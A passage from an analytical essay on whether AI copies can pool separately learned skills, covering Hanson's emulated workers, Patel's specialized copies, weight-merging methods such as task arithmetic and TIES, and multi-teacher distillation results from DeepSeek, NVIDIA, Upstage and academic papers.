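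The 1,000-copy example assumes that one worker can learn every useful skill, which is possible with two skills but would not be with thousands. Hanson suggests in his talk that an em would have a career of perhaps a century, as the em experiences it, before its mind became too inflexible to compete. An em that spent 12 hours a day of that century learning, and did no other work, could learn about 43 skills that take 10,000 hours each. Since nobody can combine ems, an economy with more skills than that would need ems with different sets of skills. The limit may not apply to a neural network, which can learn from many examples at once on many computers. But if each worker can learn only a limited amount, copying alone can't produce a worker who knows everything.

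Some ems would have narrower jobs than others. An em's speed depends on its hardware, and Hanson expects fast ems, including managers and programmers, to coordinate many tasks, and slow ems to do fewer tasks better.

Short-lived copies, which Hanson calls *spurs*, would do most em work. An employer makes a spur at the start of the workday, and by the end of the day it has retired or been deleted. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but nobody learns from the tasks they do. In Hanson's example, a plumber makes 1,000 copies every morning. Each does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. The copies do 2,000 hours of plumbing a day, but after 20 years the plumber remembers only two-hour workdays, so he has gained experience no faster than a person who works part-time.

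Copying also lets employers reproduce groups of specialists who work well together. A developer who can make 500 copies of each specialist at once avoids Jones's knowledge trap, in which nobody wants to specialize first. Patel suggests that firms will copy whole teams with complementary skills, such as the early staff of SpaceX, and set them to work on 1,000 projects at the same time. Hanson expects ems to copy whole teams too, partly because if a team starts and ends together, no outside colleagues will remember conversations that the copies have forgotten.

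In *Hanson's Predictions*, the economist Bryan Caplan responds to five randomly chosen pages of Hanson's *The Age of Em*. He thinks most of the book's predictions are wrong, but he accepts that copying productive teams would help productive firms displace their rivals more quickly. He mainly objects to Hanson's account of what ems would want, because he expects them to serve human owners like robots rather than form groups with their own interests. This disagreement matters little for training costs, since an owner saves as much by copying an obedient worker as an independent one.

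Caplan's disagreement with Hanson about product variety is more relevant. Hanson expects an em economy to offer fewer kinds of products than today's, while Caplan expects very rich human customers to want more. With fewer kinds of products, more copies would do each kind of job, so the training for that job would get more use. More variety would spread the same number of copies across more kinds of jobs, and some narrow skills might not be used enough to justify learning them.

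### Patel's specialized copies

Patel uses the savings from copying to justify both generalist and specialist AIs. Because a firm can spread the cost of training over thousands of copies, he argues, it could sensibly give its AIs the equivalent of a PhD in every relevant field and a close knowledge of every computer system the firm uses. Later in the essay, he expects the smaller copies that the central AI sends out to be highly specialized. A copy that runs a data center, for example, might have a deep technical understanding of every component in it. He again points out that the firm can divide the cost of this knowledge among all the copies.

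Patel argues that the second group should be narrower than the first because a model needs many weights to sustain complex skills and tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words). If that is right, a firm can make a copy smaller by leaving out the skills that the copy's job doesn't require. The cost of training can't explain the difference between the groups, because copying makes both kinds of training cheap.

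Patel expects the copies to share far more factual knowledge. A plumbing model doesn't need particle physics, but leaving it out would save very little space. He writes that Llama-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, already contains more knowledge of both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert has. If human-level intelligence takes more than a trillion weights, seven billion is less than 0.7% of the total, and he thinks most known facts would eventually fit in far fewer weights than that. He compares this to the human body, where every cell carries the full set of DNA but uses only part of it.

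Patel's copies would therefore know many of the same facts but differ in what they can do well. He supports the claim about shared facts better than the claim about different skills. An existing model of modest size already holds a great many facts, though Patel cites no test for his comparison with non-experts. He says only that complex skills "seem expensive to sustain in terms of parameter count" and does not estimate how many weights a skill takes up. If complex skills needed as little room as facts, the firm would save little by leaving them out and could give every copy all of them.

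## Combining skills by arithmetic on weights

Premise 3 is that one system can combine skills that separate systems have learned, with little loss. Gietelink Oldenziel puts this most literally when he compares sharing the relevant weights to copying a file. The closest existing technique is *weight merging*, which combines several models by arithmetic on their weights, without further training. The merged network is the same size as each of the originals, so it takes no more compute to run than one of them.

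### Adding up what fine-tuning changed

The simplest merge is an average. The engineer sets each weight of the new model to the mean of that weight in the specialists. Another method, *task arithmetic*, works with the changes that fine-tuning made. If the base checkpoint has weights $W_0$ and specialist $i$ has weights $W_i$, the difference

$$\Delta W_i = W_i - W_0$$

is the specialist's *task vector*. It records how far fine-tuning moved every weight. To merge $n$ specialists, the engineer adds up their task vectors, multiplies the sum by a scaling factor $\lambda$, and adds the result to the base:

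$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_0 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta W_i$$

Setting $\lambda = 1/n$ gives the plain average of the specialists' weights, while $\lambda = 1$ adds every specialist's changes at full size.

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model. Learning to review contracts raises it to 0.80, and learning to read scans lowers it to 0.20. The two changes, +0.30 and −0.30, add up to zero, so the merged weight is 0.50 whatever the value of $\lambda$. The merged model has lost what both specialists learned in that weight, although its other weights may still carry enough of each skill.

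TIES-Merging is a method designed to limit such losses. Suppose a network has only four weights, and an engineer sets TIES to keep the three largest changes in each task vector.

| Weight | Change from contracts | Change from scans | Plain sum | Sum of the changes TIES keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| B | +0.25 | +0.35 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| C | −0.02 | +0.40 | +0.38 | +0.40 |
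| D | +0.15 | −0.01 | +0.14 | +0.15 |

TIES first sets the smallest change in each task vector to zero, assuming it is noise. This removes the −0.02 and the −0.01. Then it picks a direction for each weight and drops any change in the opposite direction. The increase on weight A is larger, so it drops the −0.20. Finally, it averages the remaining changes and scales the result before adding it to the base.

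On weight A, where the two changes conflict, TIES keeps the contract specialist's change and drops the scan specialist's. If the engineer scales the changes back to full size, the merged weight equals the contract specialist's and is 0.50 away from the scan specialist's. The plain sum would have been 0.20 away from the contract specialist's weight and 0.30 away from the scan specialist's. No rule can give one weight two values, so a merge works only to the extent that the skills don't need the same weights.

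*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) traces the averaging of separately fine-tuned models to 2022, and task arithmetic and TIES to 2023. Researchers have since proposed many refinements.

### Why the models need a common starting point

Adding or averaging weights makes sense only if each weight has the same function in every model. The models therefore need the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement and size of layers, so that their weights correspond one to one. In practice, they also need to have been trained from the same checkpoint.

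Two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same thing in different places. Suppose that in one network, unit 1 responds to dates and unit 2 to names, and in the other, the reverse. The networks work equally well, but if an engineer averages their weights, both units respond partly to dates and partly to names, and later layers can no longer distinguish dates from names. Yudkowsky's example of two AIs with different concepts of an apple makes a similar point.

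Several methods try to match up the units of such networks before merging them. Hitit and colleagues study only models fine-tuned from a common base, which don't need this matching. The hospital and the law firm could merge their models this way if both had fine-tuned the same public checkpoint, but not if each had trained a model from scratch.

### How far apart specialists can train

Specialists with a common starting point may still merge poorly if they train separately for too long. Pari, Jelassi and Agrawal (2024), in *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on mathematics and another on code. They used the version with 124 million weights and changed only some of its layers. At successive points in training, they merged the two specialists and measured how well the result predicted text that calls for both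 mathematics and code. They merged by running each input through both specialists' versions of a layer and averaging the outputs, rather than combining the weights themselves.

With more fine-tuning, both specialists kept improving at their own subject, but the merged model improved quickly at first and then slowly got worse. Meanwhile, the patterns of numbers that the two specialists computed from the same text became less alike. Pari and colleagues conclude that specialists can become too different to merge. The evidence is suggestive, but training time and the difference between the specialists increased together, so we can't tell which made the merged model worse. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data to keep the specialists compatible did not help.

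They also tried adding *routers*, small trained components that set how much to rely on each specialist for each token. Routers improved the results, as did letting them draw on neighboring layers, but the gains soon leveled off. Fine-tuning the base model directly on the target material still worked better. On the task that combined mathematics and code, the loss (a measure of prediction error) was 1.17 for merging and 1.04 for fine-tuning, which correspond to typical probabilities of 31% and 35% for the correct next token. The gap was wider on two tasks that involved only code, with probabilities of 33% for merging and 40% for fine-tuning on one, and 26% and 36% on the other.

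Pari and colleagues propose that specialists should instead cooperate through well-defined inputs and outputs, such as ordinary language. A programmer can use someone else's software library without knowing how it works, and a mathematician and a biologist can model a disease together by talking. The proposal, which they do not test, abandons premise 3. The specialists would stay separate and divide the work, much like the agents in Krier and colleagues' patchwork. They would still risk losing details when they hand work to each other.

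A more recent experiment suggests that the critical point depends on how engineers merge. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights to specialize in mathematics, code, following instructions, working in several languages, or safety. They saved each specialist at eight stages, from a quarter to five times the amount of training that was best for it alone. Simple averaging worked best with undertrained specialists, and by the last stage it had lost 14 to 23 percentage points on average. TIES worked best with specialists trained well past their own optimum, scoring 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than it did with specialists at the optimum.

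Kozodoi and colleagues hypothesize that long training adds many small or conflicting changes, which TIES removes and averaging keeps. They also trained only *adapters*, small sets of extra weights added to a fixed base model, and this may have kept the specialists close enough to merge. In an earlier study of smaller vision and language models, which Kozodoi and colleagues discuss, Horoi and colleagues (2025) found that overtraining worsened results with TIES too. So it is unclear whether specialists in general can train for longer without becoming harder to merge, or only adapters on certain models can.

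### How reliably merging works

Anyone can download thousands of fine-tuned models, so it would be useful if merging could pool what they have learned. Hitit and colleagues tested this on four Llama and Qwen base models with 3 to 8 billion weights each. For each base model, they collected 12 public fine-tuned versions with varied and sometimes conflicting aims. They merged random subsets of these versions using six methods and scored the merged models on 16 general benchmarks.

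Only a quarter of the fine-tuned versions had a higher average benchmark score than their base model. Merging two fine-tuned versions by task arithmetic beat the base about half the time, and merging six or more always did, but the gain was small, reaching about one percentage point with all 12. The merge of all 12 also beat the best single version for three of the four base models. For the fourth, which had an unusually strong fine-tuned version, the merge scored 0.58 points lower than that version.

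More elaborate methods did worse. The average gain from TIES never reached 0.2 points. Two newer methods, which reshape the changes instead of only adding them up, got steadily worse as the number of models grew, and with 12 models they scored 2.4 and 5.4 points below the base model. Both moved the weights much further from the base than task arithmetic did.

These scores measure general ability, whereas premise 3 is about how much of each specialist's own skill survives. Tests with planned specialists come closer to measuring that, and they also show limits. In one test with six specialists, described in the next section, the best weight merge kept only 42.3% of the specialists' average gain over the starting model. For customer support, *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) compares merging with joint fine-tuning, which trains one model on all the tasks together. Merging several specialists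 did not match joint fine-tuning, and adding a fourth specialist to three did not improve the average score.

This may have a general cause. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically in *Why Do More Experts Fail?* that a network has limited room for separate sets of changes, so each additional model contributes less than the one before. They find that past a certain number, further models add almost nothing. If they are right, merging could work well for combining two skills but not for building a system that does everything.

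Some combinations fail badly even when the number of models is small. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) reports that certain sets of tasks cause severe performance losses under every merging method tested. The failures correlated with differences in how the specialists represented their inputs, as Pari and colleagues would expect, but hardly at all with measures of conflict between the weights. Opposing weight changes can cancel out, as in the toy case above, but such conflicts may not be the main reason real merges fail.

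Engineers may be able to predict and avoid some bad merges. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 22 merges, 7 destructive and 15 harmless. Of 14 predictions made before testing, 12 were correct. This is better than chance, although always guessing "harmless" would have been right for about two-thirds of the 22 merges.

### A merge of two Olmo specialists

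The best recent result for premise 3 comes from *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (October 2026), in which Yang, Fan and colleagues merged a mathematics model and a coding model. Other researchers had made both specialists from Olmo 3 7B, an openly available model with seven billion weights. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely.

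Task arithmetic applies every specialist's changes to every input. A change that helps with code therefore also affects the model when it is doing mathematics. Yang and colleagues ask instead that each layer of the merged model reproduce, as closely as possible, what each specialist's layer would compute from the inputs that specialist typically receives. A layer mostly multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights, so the best fit has an exact solution that needs no training:

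$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_0 + \Big(\sum_i \Delta W_i\, G_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i G_i\Big)^{-1}$$

Here $G_i$ summarizes how strongly each input to the layer occurs in specialist $i$'s work, and which inputs occur together. RegMean, an earlier merging method from 2023, used the same formula but took the inputs from each task's training data. Yang and colleagues take them from answers the specialists generate.

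For a single weight, $G_i$ is just the average square of that weight's input. In the toy case, contracts moved a weight by +0.30 and scans moved it by −0.30. Suppose the average squared input is 9 when the model reads contracts and 1 when it reads scans. The merged change is then

$$\frac{0.30 \times 9 - 0.30 \times 1}{9 + 1} = +0.24$$

The weight moves most of the way toward the specialist that relies on it more. If the two specialists' inputs had the same statistics, the formula would give the plain average of their changes. If their inputs didn't overlap at all, the merged layer could reproduce both specialists exactly.

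In the experiment, each specialist answered 256 practice problems. Yang and colleagues kept the 175 mathematics answers that were correct and complete and the 92 programs that passed all their tests. Each specialist then processed its own kept answers once while software recorded the inputs to every layer. The whole procedure took about 10 hours on a single graphics processor. The table gives scores as percentages, and those for mathematics and code are averages of the published results.

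| Model | Mathematics (5 benchmarks) | Code (2 benchmarks) | All 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 26.2 | 45.0 | 31.6 |
| Mathematics specialist | 56.9 | 66.9 | 59.8 |
| Code specialist | 44.0 | 77.7 | 53.6 |
| Merged model | 55.2 | 75.8 | 61.1 |

The merged model kept about 94% of each specialist's gain in its own field. Yang and colleagues emphasize that it beat both specialists on the overall average, but their averages are easy to beat because each specialist is weak in the other's field. An operator who kept both checkpoints and sent every problem to the right one would have scored 62.8, slightly more than the merged model's 61.1. The merged model is still more useful for jobs that need both skills at once, or when the operator can't tell in advance which skill a job needs.

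The two skills were also unusually easy to combine. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the average code score from 45.0 to 66.9, so the specialists had learned many of the same things. This training had also changed each weight by only about one step of the 16-bit number format used to store the models. Simple task arithmetic did about as well as the new method on one of the mathematics benchmarks and on both code benchmarks.

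The new method's advantage appeared on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, where it scored 40.0 and task arithmetic scored 34.2. The researchers got this advantage only by discarding answers in which the mathematics specialist had fallen into endless repetition. There were only 19, but they were extremely long, and including them in the calculation lowered the score to 34.2. With 30 problems, a gap of 5.8 points could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of discarding those answers runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 13.3.

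Specialists this close to their base may be common in large models. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola randomly changed the weights of pretrained models and looked for versions that did better at particular tasks. Such versions were very rare in small or poorly trained models but plentiful in large, well-trained ones. This is encouraging for merging, because small changes are less likely to conflict. But Gan and Isola combined their specialists by majority vote instead of merging them. Voting needs an answer from every specialist, so, like the mixture of 1,000 predictors described earlier, it takes more computation as specialists are added.

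### Why one skill is hard to cut out

All of these methods merge everything that fine-tuning changed. Gietelink Oldenziel's comparison requires more precision, because an AI must find the weights relevant to contract law before it can share them. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tested whether a network's skills sit in separate parts that someone could keep or remove.

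The researchers first trained small networks on two unrelated families of artificial puzzles. Each puzzle asks whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string of zeros and ones is odd or even. The researchers then removed as many units as they could while keeping the ability to solve one family. In many cases, a little retraining restored some of the ability to solve the other family, so the remaining units served both. How much the two skills overlapped varied between networks, even with identical training data.

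They found a similar result in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They removed the units that seemed to matter least for predicting Python code, then retrained the model briefly on Python. They did the same with a version that had units removed at random. After a moderate amount of retraining, both versions did equally well. If the model's Python skill had been in particular units, the version that kept those units should have done better.

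Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they chose units by a simple method and that a better one might separate skills more cleanly. In the small networks, extra training with a penalty on unneeded connections did separate the two families. The researchers also trained small new models to reproduce a larger model's outputs, which teaches the skill from scratch, but they did not try to move the weights behind a skill into another network. Moving them would be at least as hard as cutting the skill out, because an engineer would have to find the skill in one network and then make it work with what the other network already contained.

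A skill may also depend on simpler ones. In another experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a hard puzzle together with the four easier puzzles it was built from, and 27 of the networks learned the hard one. When they trained 40 networks on the hard puzzle alone, none learned it within two billion examples. The puzzle is contrived, and the researchers don't claim that most real skills work this way. If a skill does, a file that held only that skill would be of little use to a model without the simpler ones.

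### What can be shared as a file

The comparison with copying a file is exact for a whole model, although the copy replaces the receiving model instead of adding to it.

Copying also works for a single fine-tune of a shared base, because anyone with the same base checkpoint can add the task vector and get exactly the same specialist. If the developer trained an adapter, the file is small. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an adapter of the kind Kozodoi and colleagues used needs about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the layer's 16.8 million weights. An operator can store thousands of adapters and load the one each job needs.

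Fine-tuning a model for some tasks can also make it worse at others. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* blended specialists with their own base models in different proportions. On public tasks, a blend that was 70% specialist averaged 58.1 on what the specialist had trained for and 23.3 on other things, while a blend that was 30% specialist averaged 49.7 and 29.6. Adding several fine-tunes at once can produce a model that performs close to the level of all of them, as with the two Olmo models, or much worse than any of them, and nobody can yet reliably predict which from the files alone.

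The comparison mostly fails for a single skill inside a trained model, because no one knows how to find a set of weights that holds that skill and nothing else. A developer can make a file for a skill by fine-tuning a model on it, but the file also contains whatever else the fine-tuning changed, and it works properly only with the base model it came from. The four leading companies that Gietelink Oldenziel names each train their own models, so a company that received another's task vector for a new skill could not simply add it to its own model.

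## Combining skills by training one model on several specialists

A developer who can't combine two specialists by arithmetic on their weights can instead train another model (the *student*) to imitate both of them (the *teachers*), which is called distillation. Distillation takes more computing than merging, but the models don't have to store a skill in the same weights, because the student learns only from the teachers' outputs. Some large AI developers now distill a whole group of specialists into one model before releasing it, and their results support premise 3 better than merging does.

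### Learning from several teachers

Developers call the method *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*. "On-policy" means that the student practises on answers it has written itself. The method has four steps:

1. The developer copies one checkpoint several times and trains each copy in a different domain, such as contracts or scans. These specialists are the teachers.
2. The student, which usually starts from the same checkpoint, receives a question from one of the domains and writes an answer.
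3. Software passes the answer to the specialist for that domain. The specialist doesn't write its own answer. At each token, it computes how likely it would have been to write that token or any other.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's.

In an older form of distillation, the student model trains on answers that the teacher wrote, so it doesn't practice recovering from its own mistakes. It needs that skill when it works alone, because it has to continue from whatever it has already written. In on-policy training, the student writes its own answers and is corrected where they go wrong.

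Suppose that at some point in an answer, the student gives the next token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the teacher gives it $q(v)$. Training reduces the *reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between them:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum covers every possible next token. It is zero when the student and the teacher assign identical probabilities, and it is large when the student assigns high probability to tokens that have low probability under the teacher. The divergence is "reverse" because it weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's.

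For example, suppose the student is explaining a lease and has written "The tenant", and that only "must" or "may" could come next. The student gives each word a probability of 0.5. The contracts specialist gives "must" 0.9 and "may" 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51$$

If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04. The software repeats this calculation for every token, so a 2,000-token answer provides 2,000 corrections. In reinforcement learning, the model often gets only one score for the whole answer.

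A version that takes less compute scores only the token the student wrote. If the student wrote "may", the score is $\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or −1.61, and training makes "may" less likely at that point. If it wrote "must", the score is $\ln(0.9/0.5)$, or +0.59, and training makes "must" more likely. The student writes each word half the time, so the average score is −0.51, which is the full divergence with the sign reversed. Both versions push the student in the same direction on average, but the single-token version takes noisier steps.

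### Specialists that exist only during training

For its DeepSeek-V4 models, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) trained a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. It also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning. It then used more than ten specialists as teachers for a single student model. This distillation step replaced the round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks used for the company's previous models. DeepSeek writes that distillation practically avoids the performance loss that weight merging and mixed training often cause.

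The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights, so a developer can't easily keep ten such teachers in memory at once. DeepSeek stores their weights centrally and loads each teacher when it is needed to train the student. The company also sorts the training examples by teacher to avoid loading the same parts repeatedly. It says the system can support an effectively unbounded number of teachers. Memory may therefore not limit how many skills a developer can combine, but each new domain still requires a trained specialist and practice questions.

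The report on NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a model with 550 billion weights, explains why a developer would train specialists and then combine them. NVIDIA first used reinforcement learning to train one model on many kinds of task at once. As it added more kinds, each batch contained fewer training examples of any one kind, so the model learned less about each domain from a batch. Balancing the domains also became harder. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialists, each with its own data and methods, and distilled them into the generalist. It then trained new specialists from the improved generalist and repeated the process.

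A single model can learn only so much at a time, which remains a reason to specialize even when skills can be copied. The company trains specialists for a similar reason, but it uses them only to teach the one generalist that customers get. Every instance of that generalist has whatever it retained from all the specialists.

The table shows how much it retained on eight benchmarks. The *recovery rate* is the share of the original gap between student and teacher that training closed. A rate of 100% means the student matched the teacher.

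| Benchmark | What it tests | Student before | Teacher | Student after | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | Working through a command line | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 172.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 65.8 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 88.1% |
| GDPVal | Office work, such as reports and spreadsheets | 28.9 | 49.5 | 46.7 | 86.4% |
| OmniScience Non-Hallucination | Declining to answer instead of inventing facts | 46.3 | 87.0 | 78.7 | 79.6% |
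| BrowseComp | Long searches on the web | 31.0 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 67.0% |
| IMOAnswerBench | Olympiad mathematics | 84.5 | 92.5 | 88.6 | 51.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | 87.4 | 92.4 | 89.0 | 32.0% |
| HLE | Expert-level exam questions | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 | 16.9% |

Across all 11 benchmarks in the report, the student gained about 78% of the teachers' combined lead. On Terminal Bench it outscored its teacher, mainly on data science tasks. NVIDIA suggests it may have carried over something it learned from the office-work teacher. If so, combining skills made the model better at one of them, which would favor generalists.

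The student learned much less from the teacher on HLE. NVIDIA attributes this to the teacher having gained its lead by training on a large set of solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro that the student had not seen. On-policy distillation corrects what the student writes, so it works best when the student already takes the right approach some of the time. If the student almost never tries a line of reasoning, the teacher has little chance to reward it. On this account, distillation is better at teaching a model to choose well among things it can already do than at giving it new abilities.

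Teachers can also be hard to learn from when they were trained differently from the student. NVIDIA's teachers all came from the same base model, but several had their own fine-tuning data, and distilling them directly worked poorly. NVIDIA solved much of this problem by briefly fine-tuning the student on some of the teachers' data first. This warm-up raised the student's score from 35.3 to 46.7 on GDPVal and from 33.0 to 44.4 on BrowseComp, but made almost no difference on HLE, where the score was 26.3 without it and 26.7 with it.

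Other developers have used the same method. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a 120-billion-weight model that learned from specialists in video, in using tools with images, and in alignment (behaving as people want). Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 250 billion weights. Upstage trained twelve specialists in areas such as coding, office tasks and conversations involving software tools, then distilled all twelve into one model.

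### Specialists that have moved far from their base

The two Olmo specialists described earlier were easy to merge because reinforcement learning had barely changed their weights. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied specialists whose weights had changed more. The researchers, most of whom work at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, made six copies of an internal version of Qwen3.6, a model with 35 billion weights. They trained each copy in a different capability, using large-scale fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The six capabilities were following instructions, interpreting images and video, carrying out business tasks with tools, understanding business questions, general reasoning, and reasoning in a particular domain.

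To measure how far the specialists had moved, Liang and colleagues compared the student's 32 most likely tokens at each point with the specialist's. On average, the two lists shared only 69% of their tokens in general reasoning, but 86% in interpreting images and video.

The researchers then tried to combine the six specialists into one model of the same size. The original student averaged 70.10 across the six capabilities, and the specialists, each scored on its own capability, averaged 73.67.

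| Method | Average score | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers | 70.48 | 10.7% |
| Averaging the weights | 70.96 | 24.1% |
| Distillation on answers the specialists wrote | 70.96 | 24.2% |
| Plain multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| TIES | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Best earlier distillation method | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| *Branch and Consolidate*, first stage | 73.36 | 91.3% |
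| *Branch and Consolidate*, both stages | 73.57 | 97.0% |

Plain distillation did worse than TIES, even though TIES involves no training, and left the student worse at business tasks than before. The full method adds four things to plain distillation, and the researchers tested the first stage by removing one at a time.

The method starts by averaging the weights of the student and all six specialists. The averaged model isn't good enough to use as a finished model, but its likely next tokens overlap more with each specialist's than the original student's do, which makes the specialists' corrections more useful. Starting from the original student instead lowered recovery from 91.3% to 71.4%, so merging and distillation are complementary here.

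The student also practises on questions that the specialist answered correctly and the original student got wrong. Later in training, it retries questions it has failed. With random questions, recovery was 77.4%. The student and the specialist probably already agreed on most of those questions, so the student had little to learn from them. Drawing on ten times as many random questions raised recovery only to 83.5%.

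Each specialist has the same influence on the student, regardless of how long its answers are. General reasoning answers averaged about 5,500 tokens, and answers about images and video about 1,100. If every token counted equally, one general reasoning answer would have as much influence as about five image or video answers. Counting tokens equally reduced recovery to 60.7%. The tool-based business tasks got the largest share of the training, but performance on them still ended up below the original student's level.

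Finally, a frozen copy of the averaged model acts as a seventh teacher on questions that the original student could already answer. It keeps the student from moving too far from its starting point. Without this teacher, recovery was 60.8%.

After the first stage, general reasoning still lagged. Liang and colleagues averaged the general reasoning specialist into the student again and trained the resulting model for ten more updates. The new average matched the domain reasoning specialist less closely, so they also brought that specialist back as a teacher. The first-stage student was the teacher for the other four capabilities. When the researchers left out the domain reasoning teacher, general reasoning improved just as much, but overall recovery fell to 85.0%. Repairing one skill can therefore damage another, even when the developer has all the specialists available.

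Not counting the training of the specialists, the two stages took 585 processor-hours on H100 graphics processors, or about 18 hours on the 32 that the researchers used. Combining the skills takes very little computing time per copy if the model is copied 1,000 times or more.

The recovery rate is less certain than its decimal place suggests. The specialists' average lead was only 3.6 points, so the second stage's rise from 91.3% to 97.0% amounts to about 0.2 points. The final model also beat the specialist in images and video by 1.27 points, which partly offsets small shortfalls in the other five capabilities. If that surplus weren't counted, the recovery rate would be 91%. Four of the six capabilities were tested on the company's private benchmarks, so outsiders can't repeat those tests.

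In a second experiment, using public models and data, Liang and colleagues combined five specialists based on Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights. The specialists had a much larger lead this time, averaging 71.0 against the student's 44.1 before training. The combined model scored 70.4, a recovery rate of 97.5%, compared with 94.1% for the best earlier method and 26.1% for averaging the weights.

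Two of these five specialists resemble the hospital's and law firm's models. On medical exam questions, the student scored 69.5, the specialist 80.7 and the combined model 77.3, so the combined model kept about 70% of the specialist's gain. On legal questions, the scores were 61.8, 73.4 and 71.6, so it kept about 84%. The average across all five was higher partly because the combined model beat the specialist in using tools, where the student started at only 5.3. For a hospital choosing between the medical specialist and the combined model, the 3.4 points lost in medicine matter more than the average. In the 1,000-copy example, a 1% loss in productivity was enough to make specialists the better choice.

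The number of skills may also matter. Liang and colleagues report that they have used the method internally with dozens of specialists, which is still far fewer than the number of skills in the economy. With dozens of specialists, training long enough for the slowest skill takes a lot of compute, and it becomes more important to decide how much training to give each skill, a problem they leave for future work.

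Developers have not settled on the best way to compare the student with its teachers. DeepSeek compares probabilities across the entire vocabulary because it found the one-token version unstable. NVIDIA reports that comparing more tokens brought no improvement in preliminary tests and hurt some computer-use tasks. In *Branch and Consolidate*, using only the token the student wrote reduced recovery from 91.3% to 72.6%, while weighting tokens by the teacher's probabilities reduced it to 44.6%. This sensitivity to details suggests that high recovery still requires a lot of engineering.

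### When the models have different designs

The method in *Branch and Consolidate* begins by averaging weights, so, like merging, it requires all the specialists to branch from the student and have its architecture. Liang and colleagues did not test teachers of other designs or sizes.

Distillation is less restrictive without the averaging step, because the two models can have different layers. It is still simplest when both divide text into tokens in the same way, since it compares their probabilities for the same tokens. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super to match the outputs of the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra on a trillion tokens of text, without copying any of the larger model's weights.

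Upstage copied weights between two models with different architectures. It transferred every part of Solar Open 1 that still fitted into its successor, Solar Open 2. These parts came to 5.69 billion weights, or 2.3% of the new model, and the rest started from random values. In a test with a slightly smaller model, the transfer reduced the text needed to reach a given level of accuracy from 21.5 billion tokens to 12.6 billion. But Solar Open 2 still had to learn most of what it knows from text.

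### Harder problems than the student practised on

A recovery rate measures how well the student does at the kinds of task it trained for. A good expert can also handle problems harder than those she practised on. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested whether students also get this ability from their teachers.

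The first experiment used a very small model and artificial arithmetic problems. The model first learned problems with 2 to 10 operations. A copy then practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations and became the teacher, and the student learned from it on the same problems. On those problems, the student gained 93% to 96% of what the teacher had gained. On problems with 15 to 17 operations, which neither had practised, the student gained only 76% to 86% of what the teacher had gained.

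The result was worse with larger models. Wang and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, by reinforcement learning on different sets of mathematics problems. They distilled these specialists into another copy, first one at a time and then in combinations. They also used Qwen3-32B, a larger and stronger model, as a teacher. Across these experiments, students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on easier benchmarks close to their training. On competition problems, they scored 2% to 16% lower than they had before distillation.

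Students taught by a single specialist fell by an average of 8.56 points on the competition problems, while the specialists themselves fell by 11.43. Students taught by several specialists fell by 11.18 points, compared with 15.73 for models trained on the same mixtures by reinforcement learning. Distillation thus caused less forgetting than the reinforcement learning it would replace. It also changed the weights less, which may be part of the reason, although Wang and colleagues did not show that the smaller changes reduced forgetting.

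The students' loss did not come only from their teachers. Qwen3-32B was better than the original student at most of the competition problems, but students that learned from it still fell by 2.96 points. However, the way the researchers grouped the benchmarks makes some loss likely. They counted a benchmark as close to the training only if all three specialists kept more than 97% of the original model's score on it, so every benchmark on which a specialist had clearly got worse went into the other group.

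The loss disappeared when Wang and colleagues kept Qwen3-32B as the teacher but replaced 10% of the school-level practice problems with problems from a broader collection. The student beat the original model on all five benchmarks, and on one set of competition problems it scored 100, above its teacher's 95. However, on some of the hardest problems, this test gave credit if any of eight attempts succeeded, while the earlier tests used the average of eight attempts. The broader collection may also have brought the practice problems closer to the competition problems.

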